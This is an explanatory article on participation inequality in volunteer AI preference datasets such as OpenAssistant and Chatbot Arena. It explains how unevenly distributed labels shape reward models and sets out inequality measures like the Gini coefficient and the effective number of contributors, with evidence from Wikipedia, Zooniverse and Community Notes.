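# Participation inequality and dominant contributors in volunteer preference datasets

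## Volunteer preference data and the reward models trained on it

Participation inequality is the uneven spread of contributions among participants in a shared project. Volunteer preference datasets are collections of judgements that unpaid people give online about AI chatbots' answers. A contributor is anyone who writes, rates, ranks or votes in such a dataset, as far as an account or IP address can identify one person. In such projects, a small group of prolific contributors, or power users, usually does a large share of the work. Developers use the judgements to rank chatbots and train new ones, so a system that supposedly reflects what people like may mostly reflect what that group likes.

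The two most important projects here are OpenAssistant and Chatbot Arena. OpenAssistant grew out of the open-source machine learning community as a public alternative to the feedback data that a few laboratories kept private. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) describe how more than 13,500 volunteers wrote both sides of practice conversations with an assistant, then rated and ranked one another's messages. Chatbot Arena is a free website where anyone can put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, a collaboration between several universities, launched it in spring 2023. It later became a separate project called LMArena, and had over 3 million votes by the time *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) appeared.

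### How one label comes about

Suppose a visitor to Chatbot Arena asks for an explanation of why bread rises that an eight-year-old would understand. The platform draws two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". Model A gives two friendly sentences about yeast blowing bubbles, while Model B gives six careful paragraphs on fermentation and gluten. The visitor can continue the conversation, then votes for one of the models, declares a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, nobody can judge a model by its reputation. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because it is hard to hold so many users to the same grading standard.

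If the visitor picks A, the choice is recorded as a preference label, a judgement that one answer is better than another. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical preference dataset as a list of triples, each containing a prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer. The triple doesn't include who the visitor was or why they chose A, whether for its tone, for its length or because they were in a hurry.

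Ranking several replies at once produces many comparisons, because an ordering of K replies contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. On OpenAssistant, volunteers dragged two or more replies to the same message into order of preference. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had paid labelers rank four to nine answers at a time. Each labeler therefore produced 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt.

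### From labels to a score

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, its score for that answer. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing the last layer. Each label gives only the winner of a pair of answers, not a score, so training requires a way to relate winners to scores.

That something is nearly always the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

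$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, two points about 88%, and three points about 95%. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) is an early paper on the method, in which people compared short clips of a system's behaviour. It compares this to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

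Training then runs the formula backwards. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the developer looks for scores under which the recorded choices would have been as unsurprising as possible. The measure of surprise is the log-loss, summed over all N labels:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x_i,\,y_i^+) - r(x_i,\,y_i^-))}}$$

with $x_i$ the prompt, $y_i^+$ the preferred answer and $y_i^-$ the rejected one. Take the bread example. If the reward model currently scores both answers the same, the visitor's label adds 0.69 to the total. If the model already puts the short answer one point ahead, the label adds only 0.31, and if it puts the long answer one point ahead, 1.31. Training adjusts the model's parameters, over many thousands of labels, to bring the total down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure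 as logistic regression on differences in reward. Since only differences enter the formula, adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 4.2 has no meaning by itself, and the sensible test of a reward model is whether it predicts comparisons that it did not see in training.

The reward model then takes over from the people. In the procedure of Ouyang and colleagues, a language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score higher. The quantity it maximises is roughly

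$$r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the version from which it started, and β sets the strength of a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. Without the penalty, the language model can find answers that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. This last stage of InstructGPT used 31,000 prompts and no human labels at all. A preference that somebody expressed about one answer thus affects answers that no human being has ever read, which is the point of the method, and also why it matters so much where the labels came from.

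Some developers use Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this technique replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit one and still contains no theory of whose preferences count.

### One term per label, none per person

The loss sums over labels, so someone who gave 500 labels contributes 500 terms and someone who gave one contributes one. The formula doesn't identify who gave each label, so 500 labels from one person count the same as 500 labels from 500 people. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explicitly treats all comparisons as binary and "of equal weight". This is fair between labels but unfair between people whenever some of them give far more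 labels than others.

Researchers do adjust the weights for other reasons. Chatbot Arena's ranking uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but fits one score for each chatbot instead of one for each answer. The platform deliberately shows closely matched chatbots more often, so Chiang and colleagues divide each vote's term by the probability of showing that pair. Ouyang and colleagues divide each ranking's loss by its number of pairs and keep those pairs together in one training step, because their reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs from all rankings together. The arithmetic of reweighting is therefore routine, but neither correction accounts for how many comparisons each judge contributes.

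Newer reward models, like those trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, do not take into account who cast each vote. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about two answers before it grades them. Its training penalises the distance between its grades and the recorded human grades, which the report calls "ground-truth". Part of the training data is a subset of a public release of Arena votes, which people cast for a leaderboard. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data mix.

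Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one of their main examples, since developers pool the data anonymously. They prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the other answers, averaged over the hidden context as well. The theorem takes the mix of annotators as given. In a real dataset, each annotator's weight in that mix is their share of the labels, so someone who supplied a tenth of the labels has a tenth of the weight, however many others took part.

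In OpenAssistant, several volunteers ranked the same set of replies independently, and Kilcher and colleagues merged their rankings using ranked pairs, a voting rule also called Tideman's method. The rule compares replies two at a time, accepts the most lopsided results first, and skips any that would contradict those already accepted. For example, if two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C, then A and B each beat C by three votes to none, A beats B by two to one, and the consensus is A, B, C. Only the consensus goes into training, so the other volunteers can outvote an eccentric ranker on any one set of replies. However, someone who ranks all day still has a vote on a great many sets. Arena has no equivalent step, because each visitor brings a new prompt and is the only judge of the answers to it. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons also had a single judge, to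 save money.

### Supplying text and supplying judgements

So far the volunteer has been a judge. Volunteers also write, and the influence they gain by writing is of a different sort.

OpenAssistant offered writing and judging as separate tasks. Volunteers could write an opening prompt or a reply, playing either the assistant or the person asking. They could also label other people's messages for spam and quality, or rank replies. A written reply can serve as a demonstration, which a language model learns to imitate more or less word by word, including its phrasing, its facts and habits such as opening with an apology. A judgement changes the score of existing text, which can push a model towards answers that the judge would never have written. Dominant contributors therefore shape what the model learns to say through the text they write, and its standard of quality through their rankings.

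The influence of prompts is easy to overlook, but they determine what each comparison is about. In the InstructGPT project, OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts, and hired labelers did the judging. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they were implicitly aligning the model to what the customers found valuable, even though no customer ranked anything for the reward model. They accepted at most 200 prompts from any one user ID.

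On Arena, the same visitor supplies the prompt and the verdict, while the chatbots supply the answers. Developers can later use the prompts without the verdicts. For another stage of training, the developers of Nemotron 3 Nano took conversations from a dataset that LMSYS had collected and had other language models write new responses, so the original users influenced that model through their questions but not through their opinions of the answers. OpenAssistant combined the roles most fully, because volunteers wrote the replies as well as ranking them, whereas InstructGPT's labelers ranked the output of models. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this difference partly explains why their reinforcement learning brought smaller and less consistent gains than OpenAI had reported.

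A count of "contributions" that adds prompts, replies and rankings together doesn't distinguish writing from judging. Someone may have written a large part of a dataset but judged almost none of it, in which case they had little influence on the standard the reward model learned.

### Volunteers and paid annotators

A paid annotator's employer decides how much work there is and who gets it. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, then trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They kept the team small because it is easier to communicate with a few full-time contractors.

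Volunteers have no assigned workload and can leave whenever they like, so each person gives as many labels as they choose. OpenAssistant's organisers planned for departures by dividing the work into small, single tasks, so that others could continue a conversation if a volunteer left partway through.

Paid work can also be concentrated among a few contributors. Anthropic's 2022 project paid crowdworkers, and roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data when the researchers checked. The researchers read those workers' dialogues, listed those whose writing they thought was good, and kept in touch with them by email and chat. They had therefore reviewed and approved the concentration, whereas nobody appoints the most active contributors to a volunteer dataset.

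### Whose preferences?

People often disagree about which response is better, so it matters whose preferences a reward model learns. InstructGPT's screened, trained labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists among the method's unstated assumptions that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. Training on data with very unequal participation relies heavily on that assumption, because most of the labels come from a few people.

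Some evidence suggests that reward models can predict the preferences of people whose data they weren't trained on. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy fell only from 72.4% on the labelers in training to 69.6% on the held-out labelers. But OpenAI had selected all of these labelers partly for agreeing with its researchers, so the result may not hold for volunteers on an open website.

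How much a lopsided pool matters also depends on what the labels are for. Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, provide evidence about facts or a community's views, or hold a kind of authority as representatives of the public who are entitled to settle how the system should behave. If the aim is extension, twenty diligent people who understand the instructions are probably better than ten thousand who do not, and it is not a problem if a few people supply most of the labels. For evidence about a community's views, and still more for authority, Coyne favours a representative pool. Volunteer pools are not representative, because people choose both whether to take part and how many votes to cast.

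OpenAssistant leaned towards extension, at least in its written guidelines, which told volunteers to rank replies by accuracy, helpfulness and adherence to the rules, not by personal belief. Chatbot Arena asks visitors which answer they prefer, so its votes record personal taste, and a few frequent voters can distort the result without making any mistakes.

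## Measuring how unequal the contributions are

Suppose that 1,000 people contribute to a preference dataset. Ten of them give 1,000 labels each and the other 990 give 10 each, for a total of 19,900 labels. The mean is about 20 labels per person, but nobody gave close to 20. The top share is the fraction of all contributions that comes from the most active 1% (or 10%) of contributors. In this dataset, the ten most active people are the top 1%, and their share is about 50%.

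A top share is easy to understand, but it depends on the cutoff. In this example the top 10% of contributors gave 55% of the labels, but that figure doesn't show that the top 1% alone gave 50.3%. The Lorenz curve needs no cutoff. It ranks contributors from least to most active and plots, for each fraction of the people, the fraction of the labels they gave. If everyone contributed equally, the curve would be a straight diagonal. In the example it climbs slowly until 99% of the people account for 49.7% of the labels, then rises steeply to 100%.

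The Gini coefficient is the area between the diagonal and the curve, divided by the whole area under the diagonal. It is 0 when everyone gives the same amount and nearly 1 when one person gives everything. In the example the area under the curve is 0.254 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so the Gini coefficient is 0.246/0.5, or 0.49. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, a study of the volunteer fact-checking system on X called Community Notes, use an equivalent formula:

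$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} |n_i - n_j|}{2N^2\,\bar{n}}$$

Here $n_i$ is person i's count, N is the number of people and $\bar{n}$ is the mean count. The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two people's counts, divided by twice the mean. The result is so moderate because about 98% of the time, two of the 1,000 contributors picked at random gave exactly the same number of labels, so the gap between them is zero. The coefficient compares people, but a reward model learns from labels, and half of those come from ten people.

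The effective number of contributors starts from the labels:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i n_i\right)^2}{\sum_i n_i^2}$$

The numerator is 19,900², about 396 million. The denominator is 10 × 1,000² + 990 × 10², about 10.1 million. The effective number is therefore about 39, so the pooled labels are as concentrated as if 39 equally active people had given them. This number does not identify a particular group of 39 contributors. Political scientists use the same formula to describe party systems, and Trinity College Dublin warns against treating the result as the actual number of parties.

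Economists call the reciprocal of the effective number the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is the chance that two randomly drawn labels came from the same person, which is 2.6% in the example and would be 0.1% if all 1,000 people had contributed equally. The effective number also works like the sample size of a poll. Suppose that half of the public prefers short answers, and that the contributors are a random sample of the public who always label according to their own preference. The share of labels favouring short answers then has a standard error of 8 percentage points, the same as in a poll of 39 people. With equal contributions, the standard error would be 1.6 points.

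### The same Gini coefficient from very different datasets

*Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, points out that two distributions with the same Gini coefficient can be structured quite differently, and that the coefficient responds weakly to changes at the top of the distribution. For example, another group of 1,000 people could have 500 who give 132 labels each and 500 who give one each.

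| | Ten people dominate | Half are active |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Top 1% share | 50% | 2% |
| Top 10% share | 55% | 20% |
| Palma index | 2.7 | 33 |
| Effective number | 39 | 508 |

The Palma index, which *Disproportionate Voices* uses alongside the Gini coefficient, divides the contributions of the top 10% by those of the bottom 40%. It makes the comparison between the datasets more misleading, because it is far higher for the one in which no small group dominates. This happens because the index depends so much on how little the least active people contributed.

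Real data can show the same reversal. Community Notes has a Gini coefficient of 0.68, well above the example's 0.49, but its Herfindahl–Hirschman index of about 0.0009 corresponds to an effective number of more than 1,100 note writers.

The effective number has a limitation too, since it can stay almost the same when the number of small contributors changes greatly. It would still be about 39 if 9,900 people had given one label each, instead of 990 people giving ten each. It is best to report the effective number alongside the actual number of contributors and the top share.

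### Power laws and lognormals

Counts of contributions usually have a heavy tail, meaning that very large values are rare but common enough to make up much of the total. Researchers often go further and say that the counts follow a power law. This is a much stronger claim. It means that above some minimum, the proportion of people who gave x labels is

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$$

with the same exponent α throughout. If α is 2.5, people with 20 labels are 5.7 times rarer than people with 10, and people with 2,000 are 5.7 times rarer than people with 1,000. Each doubling costs the same factor, however far out one goes.

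In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the count follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The lognormal's tail is also heavy, but each further doubling of the count reduces the share of contributors who reach it by a larger factor than the last, so very large counts eventually become much rarer than under any power law.

Whether contributions follow a power law or a lognormal affects forecasts of the effective number of contributors. A power law has a finite variance only if its exponent is above 3 (*Complex systems approach to natural language*, 2024). The familiar rule that 20% of people hold 80% of something corresponds to an exponent of about 2.16. With an exponent of 2.5, ten times as many contributors would increase the effective number by a factor of only about 4.6, because the largest contributors in a bigger crowd tend to be more extreme. Under a lognormal, the effective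 number eventually grows in proportion to the number of contributors.

The usual evidence for a power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes. Taking logarithms of the formula gives a line with slope −α, but other distributions can look straight too. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew 100 values each from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on such a plot. A lognormal is a parabola on these axes, but a wide one bends too gently for the eye to notice.

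A close-fitting straight line also doesn't prove that data follow a power law. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* shows a line with an R² of 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect fit, on simulated data that did not come from a power law. Even when the data do follow a power law, the line's slope can give the wrong exponent. In *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, Newman generated a million numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5, and a line fitted to their histogram gave 2.26.

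Studies of online participation have nevertheless relied on R² values and log-log plots as evidence of power laws. Kostakos (2009), in *Is the crowd's wisdom biased?*, cites R² values of 0.99 and above for power laws with a cut-off in the votes per user on Amazon and BookCrossing, a book-sharing site. Chhabra and Iyengar (2019), in *Investigating Ortega Hypothesis in Q&A Portals*, present log-log plots of posts on the programming site Stack Overflow and report exponents of 3.0 for answers and 4.2 for questions.

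Clauset and colleagues propose a stricter procedure:

1. Estimate the exponent and the minimum, choosing the exponent that makes the observed counts most probable.
2. Generate many artificial datasets from the fitted power law, and measure how far each one strays from its own best fit. If no more than 10% of them stray further than the real data do, reject the power law.
3. Compare the probability of the data under the power law with their probability under rivals such as the lognormal.

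When Clauset and colleagues applied this procedure to 24 datasets that people had thought might follow power laws, seven failed the second step. Only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*, was a truly convincing power law. They could rule out the lognormal in just one case, and they conclude that distinguishing a lognormal from a power law generally takes an extremely large dataset. Measuring how concentrated an existing dataset is doesn't require this distinction, because the top share, the Gini coefficient and the effective number can all be calculated directly from the counts.

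### What to count, and for how long

The counts depend on several choices, including the unit. Chhabra and Iyengar ranked Stack Overflow's users by total posts and found that the top 1% had written 51% of the answers but only 17% of the questions. In preference data, someone who ranks 100 sets of four replies has completed 100 tasks but made 600 pairwise comparisons. To measure influence on a reward model, it makes sense to count whatever has equal weight in training. This is the comparison if every pair counts equally, or the ranking if developers divide each ranking's loss by its number of pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

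Another choice is whether to include people who signed up but contributed nothing. Showers, Tindall and Davies (2015), in *Equality of Participation Online Versus Face to Face*, analysed an experiment in which members of the public discussed health care, partly in an optional online forum. Among those who posted, the Gini coefficient was 0.47 for words written and 0.32 for number of posts. Including the silent participants raised the coefficient for words to 0.70. This choice can make a large difference on open websites. On Stack Overflow, 56% of the 6.5 million registered users had never posted a question or an answer. If another 1,000 people joined the example dataset and gave no labels, its Gini coefficient would rise from 0.49 to 0.75. The effective number would remain 39, since zeros add nothing to either sum. Including silent members is reasonable for a study of who takes up an invitation,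 but they have no influence on a model trained on the labels.

The length of the period measured also matters. If ten regulars each give 100 labels a month for ten months, and 99 new people join each month, give ten labels each and leave, the ten-month totals match those in the example. In any single month, there are only 109 contributors, the Gini coefficient is 0.41, and the top 1%, which is one person, gives 5% of the labels. Over all ten months, the top 1% gives 50%, because the regulars accumulate labels while different newcomers arrive each month. The effective number of contributors hardly changes, at 36 for a single month and 39 for the whole period.

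In Community Notes, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found a Gini coefficient of about 0.5 within single months from late 2023 onwards, compared with 0.68 for all years together. Earlier monthly values were above 0.6, and they interpret the decline as a move towards broader participation. That may be right, but we can't tell from monthly figures whether the same people contribute the most every month.

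A smaller problem is that the Gini coefficient's maximum depends on group size. With this formula the maximum is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.999 for 1,000 people but 0.9 for ten. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025), a study of Reddit, therefore divides each community's coefficient by the maximum for its size before comparing communities.

### Who counts as one person

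All these measures assume that each count belongs to one person, but websites record accounts or IP addresses. The resulting errors can be large. If each of the ten prolific contributors in the example had spread their labels evenly over ten accounts, those ten people would still have given half of the labels, but the top 1% share would appear to be about 6% instead of 50%, and the effective number 360 instead of 39.

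The opposite error occurs when many people share an IP address, as they may in a university or an office. If 200 of the light contributors shared one, they would look like a single person with 2,000 labels, and the effective number would fall to 28. Newman gives an extreme case from telephone records, in which one American number received 375,746 calls in a day, or about 260 a minute, so a great many people must have been answering.

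One person can also appear under several IP addresses, because people move between home, work and phone networks and providers reassign addresses. Someone who votes on 200 days has far more chances to appear under a new address than someone who votes once. Counts by IP address therefore probably understate the activity of the most persistent contributors, although shared addresses have the opposite effect.

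Accounts are better, especially if they are hard to duplicate. Community Notes requires a verified phone number for this reason. Even then, some accounts may not belong to people. Chhabra and Iyengar had to exclude an automated account that owns some of Stack Overflow's posts, and *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* warns that bots may distort the figures for large Reddit communities.

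### What a dataset has to publish

Measuring inequality requires a record of what each person contributed. Kostakos had more than 101 million votes from the film site IMDb, but the published data did not group them by user, so he could not tell whether a few enthusiasts had cast most of them. The Amazon and BookCrossing data did identify voters, and more than half of the users had voted only once. *A Sociophysics Approach to Measuring Democracy* (2026) shows that the number of participants in each decision is not enough to determine the Lorenz curve or the Gini coefficient, because the same totals could come from a few regulars or from a changing crowd.

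Summary figures help a little in measuring inequality. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a preference dataset from 3,603 paid annotators, who completed a median of 26 conversations each and a maximum of 249. From these figures, we can calculate that the top 1% supplied at most about 16% of the conversations. A full list of conversation counts per annotator, without names or text, would let us calculate every measure in this section exactly.

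To check whether the prolific contributors judged differently from everyone else, researchers need a stable pseudonymous identifier on each judgement, not just a list of counts. This is a random code that stays the same for one person throughout the dataset and does not reveal who they are. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses such codes to calculate one of its main statistics twice, first counting every pair of answers equally and then counting every annotator equally, and the results differ by less than one point in each category. The code has to be on the judgements as well as on any text that people wrote, and adding the date and task type would let others choose their own unit and period. However, a code that links all of one person's prompts may make that person easier to recognise.

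## Why a few people do most of the work in volunteer projects

The best-known claim about participation inequality is a rule of thumb from the web usability consultant Jakob Nielsen. In *The 90-9-1 Rule for Participation Inequality* (2006), he wrote that participation in a typical online community "more or less" follows this pattern: 90% of users only read, 9% contribute occasionally and 1% account for most of the contributions. Van Mierlo (2014), in *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks*, still described the rule as an informal observation from internet culture.

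The silent 90% are hard to count because many readers never open an account. Chhabra and Iyengar put Stack Overflow at about 9.9 million visitors and 7,200 new questions a day, so fewer than one visitor in a thousand asks a question on a typical day. Nielsen's rule is easier to test on contributors alone. Its top 1% of users are a tenth of all contributors, so it implies that the most active 10% of contributors do most of the work.

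### What the top tenth contributes

A few people also do most of the work in citizen science. Sauermann and Franzoni (2015), in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, studied seven projects on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help scientists with tasks such as spotting supernovae or transcribing old ships' logbooks. About 100,000 people took part in the projects' first 180 days. The most active 10% did between 71% and 88% of the work, depending on the project, with an average of 79%. The projects' Gini coefficients ranged from 0.77 to 0.91. The paper cites values of 0.75 to 0.79 for open-source software and 0.92 or more for Wikipedia.

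Participation in a later Zooniverse project was more unequal than in most of those seven. *Kilonova Seekers* (Killestein, Kelsey and colleagues, 2024) describes how about 2,000 volunteers judged whether new points of light in telescope images were real. Around 10% of them made 90% of the classifications, and the Gini coefficient was 0.9. The median volunteer classified 11 images, while several classified more than 10,000.

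Top posters on Stack Overflow account for a far larger share of the answers than of the questions, and the most active 5% wrote about three-quarters of the answers. People probably ask only when they have a problem of their own, while someone who enjoys answering can always find more questions to answer.

Community Notes has a small group of very active writers and a broad base. Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, counted 1,614,743 notes by 227,702 people in the programme's first four years, or about seven each. One account wrote 33,186 of them, 2% of the total. It flagged cryptocurrency scams and impersonators so consistently that it was probably automated. A small group also supplied a disproportionate share of the ratings, which determine whether the public sees a note. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025), in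 *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*, looked only at notes that raters had found helpful. In their updated data, from January 2024 to June 2026, the top 1% of writers wrote 36% of these notes, the next 6.5% wrote about 14%, and the remaining 92.5% wrote half. The people just below the top 1% therefore added much less than Nielsen's rule might suggest.

### Did the crowd take over Wikipedia?

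Wikipedia's founder, Jimmy Wales, argued that a small group did most of the work on the site, citing a count from December 2004 in which 2.5% of registered users had made half of the edits. In September 2006 the programmer Aaron Swartz replied that counting edits was the wrong way to measure work. He had measured how much text each edit changed in several articles and found that less active users had written much of the text.

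Kittur, Chi and colleagues (2007), in *Power of the Few vs. Wisdom of the Crowd*, tested both views on all 58 million revisions of the English Wikipedia up to July 2006. They first followed the administrators, 967 trusted users with an average of 12,280 edits each. The administrators' share of all edits peaked at 59% in late 2002 and had fallen to 10% by 2006. Their monthly total rose for most of that time, but their share fell because the number of people with fewer than 100 edits was growing much faster.

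The decline in the most active users' share of the work looks smaller when measured by words changed instead of edits. Users with more than 10,000 edits accounted for about half of all changed words at their peak and still for about 30% throughout 2005. They also added 1.81 words for every word they removed, while users with fewer than 100 edits added 0.86. These ratios go against Swartz's suggestion that occasional users supply most of the new text, although deleting bad text can also improve an article.

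These figures don't necessarily show that inequality fell, because they track a fixed category of people rather than a fixed percentage of users. The 967 administrators became a shrinking fraction of Wikipedia's users, so their share of the edits could fall even if the top 1% of users made as large a share as before. Wikipedia's very high Gini coefficient suggests that contributions remained extremely unequal. Kittur and colleagues acknowledge that their method also exaggerated the drop at the end, because people who joined in early 2006 had had little time to become administrators or make 10,000 edits.

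### How a heavy tail arises

The simplest explanation is that people differ from the start. If the amount someone contributes is proportional to their free time multiplied by their interest and skill, a person with three times the usual amount of each will contribute 27 times as much. Multiplying many such factors produces a lognormal distribution. *Thermodynamic Principles in Social Collaborations* (2012), a study of Wikipedia editing, cites evidence that users' rates of activity are lognormal. It contrasts this explanation with the view that prolific editors are "made" by what happens to them after they join.

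Wilkinson (2008) proposed a rule of the latter sort after studying hundreds of millions of contributions to four online systems. The chance that a person stops contributing is inversely proportional to the number of contributions that person has already made:

$$P(\text{stop after } n) \approx \frac{c}{n}$$

With c = 1.5, someone who has made 10 contributions has a 15% chance of stopping there, and someone who has made 1,000 has a 0.15% chance. To see what this does to a crowd, let G(n) be the fraction of people who make at least n contributions. The stopping chance is the rate at which this fraction shrinks, relative to its current size:

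$$-\frac{G'(n)}{G(n)} = \frac{c}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad G(n) \propto n^{-c}$$

The fraction who make exactly n contributions is then proportional to $n^{-(c+1)}$, which is a power law. If c is 1.5, the exponent is 2.5.

Suppose 10,000 people have each made 10 contributions. Under Wilkinson's rule with c = 1.5, about 3,200 of them reach 20 contributions, about 260 reach 100 and eight reach 1,000. If they instead had a constant 15% chance of stopping after each contribution, nearly 2,000 would reach 20, but almost certainly nobody would reach 100. A heavy tail of this kind therefore occurs only if people become less likely to stop as they contribute more.

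In *Feedback loops of attention in peer production*, Wu, Wilkinson and Huberman (2009) suggest why people might become less likely to stop as they contribute more. They studied 2.7 million links posted on Digg, a social news site, and 9.9 million YouTube videos. On both sites, the average attention a submission received grew roughly in proportion to how many its author had already made, because prolific authors had gathered more followers. Wu and colleagues assume that people stop when their latest submission gets less attention than some threshold. If typical attention is proportional to n, an author's nth submission needs only about 1/n as much luck as the first to reach that threshold. For large n, the chance of having less luck than that is also roughly proportional to 1/n, which gives Wilkinson's rule. The argument requires that even a popular author's submissions sometimes get almost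 no attention.

*Thermodynamic Principles in Social Collaborations* proposes that when a person makes several edits to one page or within a month, each edit takes less effort than the last, so people who have started find it easier to continue. Wilkinson found that the exponent of the power law is higher when contributing takes more effort, so a harder task should have fewer very prolific contributors.

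Kostakos compared two rating systems and found that the top 5% of voters on BookCrossing had cast more than 30 votes each, compared with more than seven on Amazon. Rating was harder on BookCrossing, where users needed a code from a label stuck in a physical copy of the book, while Amazon required only a written or video review. The harder procedure may have put off casual visitors and left the enthusiasts. But BookCrossing is a community of book lovers and the Amazon data covered film ratings, so the difference may have little to do with effort.

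Rewards can also widen the gap, because they usually go to people who are already active. Amazon had a "Top 500 reviewer" badge, BookCrossing had a list of high scores, and OpenAssistant used points and leaderboards. Kostakos thought Amazon's badges had brought in more votes, but mainly from a small group of heavy users. The evidence is a comparison between websites, not a study of what happened when Amazon introduced the badges. Chhabra and Iyengar add that prizes for the top contributors discourage the many people who have no hope of winning one. Active contributors also get more opportunities on Community Notes. Newcomers have to build a record as raters before they can write notes, and X alerts its most successful writers when users ask for a note on a post.

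Finally, the supply of work can favour whoever arrives first. Kilonova Seekers originally released new images once a day, at noon Universal Time, and its 25 most active volunteers did most of their classifying straight afterwards. Each image was removed once 15 people had classified it. The project finished with 643,124 classifications of 42,936 images, or almost exactly 15 each, so volunteers were using up nearly all the available work, and early arrivals took some that others could have done. Early arrivals also got much of the credit. Discovery reports named five volunteers chosen at random from those who had classified the object, and the same few names kept appearing.

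In October 2023 the team switched to an upload every three hours, partly to spread the work and the credit more fairly. The daily rush disappeared, though some volunteers still seemed to work almost non-stop. Killestein and colleagues give a single Gini coefficient for the whole period, so it isn't clear whether contributions became more equal.

### Born or made

All these mechanisms predict a heavy tail, so finding one doesn't show which of them is at work. Even a falling rate of quitting doesn't identify the mechanism. Suppose each person has a fixed chance of quitting after every contribution, and these chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Half of the people quit after their first contribution, and these are mostly people with a high chance of quitting. A third of the rest quit after their second. In general, of those who have made n contributions, 1/(n+1) stop there. By the 99th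 contribution the rate is down to 1%, which is very close to Wilkinson's rule. The rate falls because the less persistent people leave earlier, even though nobody becomes more committed.

Studies that follow the same people over time are more informative. *Wikipedians Are Born, Not Made* (Panciera, Halfaker and Terveen, 2009) compared Wikipedia editors who became prolific with those who didn't. The future prolific editors already did significantly more on their first day, so rewards and followers they gained later can't explain that initial difference. Their activity then dropped a little but stayed fairly high.

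The Zooniverse data also suggest that volunteers don't become more absorbed over time. Among those active on at least seven days, the average break between visits grew from 5.2 days after the first visit to 8.3 days after the sixth. The main contributors differed from most volunteers in coming back at all. The 73% of volunteers who took part on only one day did 15% of the work.

Practice made the top contributors faster. On their first day they were typically no quicker than anyone else, but overall they needed 14% less time per task. Still, nearly all of the inequality comes from the hours they put in. If the top 10% do 79% of the work, each of them does on average about 34 times as much as someone in the other 90%, but a 14% saving in time only allows about 1.16 times as much work per hour.

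The evidence that attention motivates contributors is weaker. Wu and colleagues looked at Digg users who had posted at least five links and then stopped. More than 4% of their fifth-from-last links had become popular, but only 2% of their last ones. These users may have quit because they were disappointed, but they may also have been losing interest already and posting less carefully. More experienced users get more attention on average, but this is ambiguous too, because the average for the 500th submission includes only people who made at least 500, and they may have been more popular all along.

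Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues came closer to an experiment. X publishes a Community Note only if its helpfulness score passes a threshold, and whether a borderline note passes is largely luck. Using data on 134,525 first notes, they compared new authors whose first note had just passed with those whose first note had just missed. About 72% of all these authors wrote again, but it was unclear whether publication made any difference. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an earlier result from Arjmandi-Lari's team, in which publication raised retention by 5%, so the updated analysis weakens what had looked like good evidence that feedback keeps people contributing. It doesn't rule out the attention loop on Digg and YouTube, since Community Notes authors write under aliases and don't build a following.

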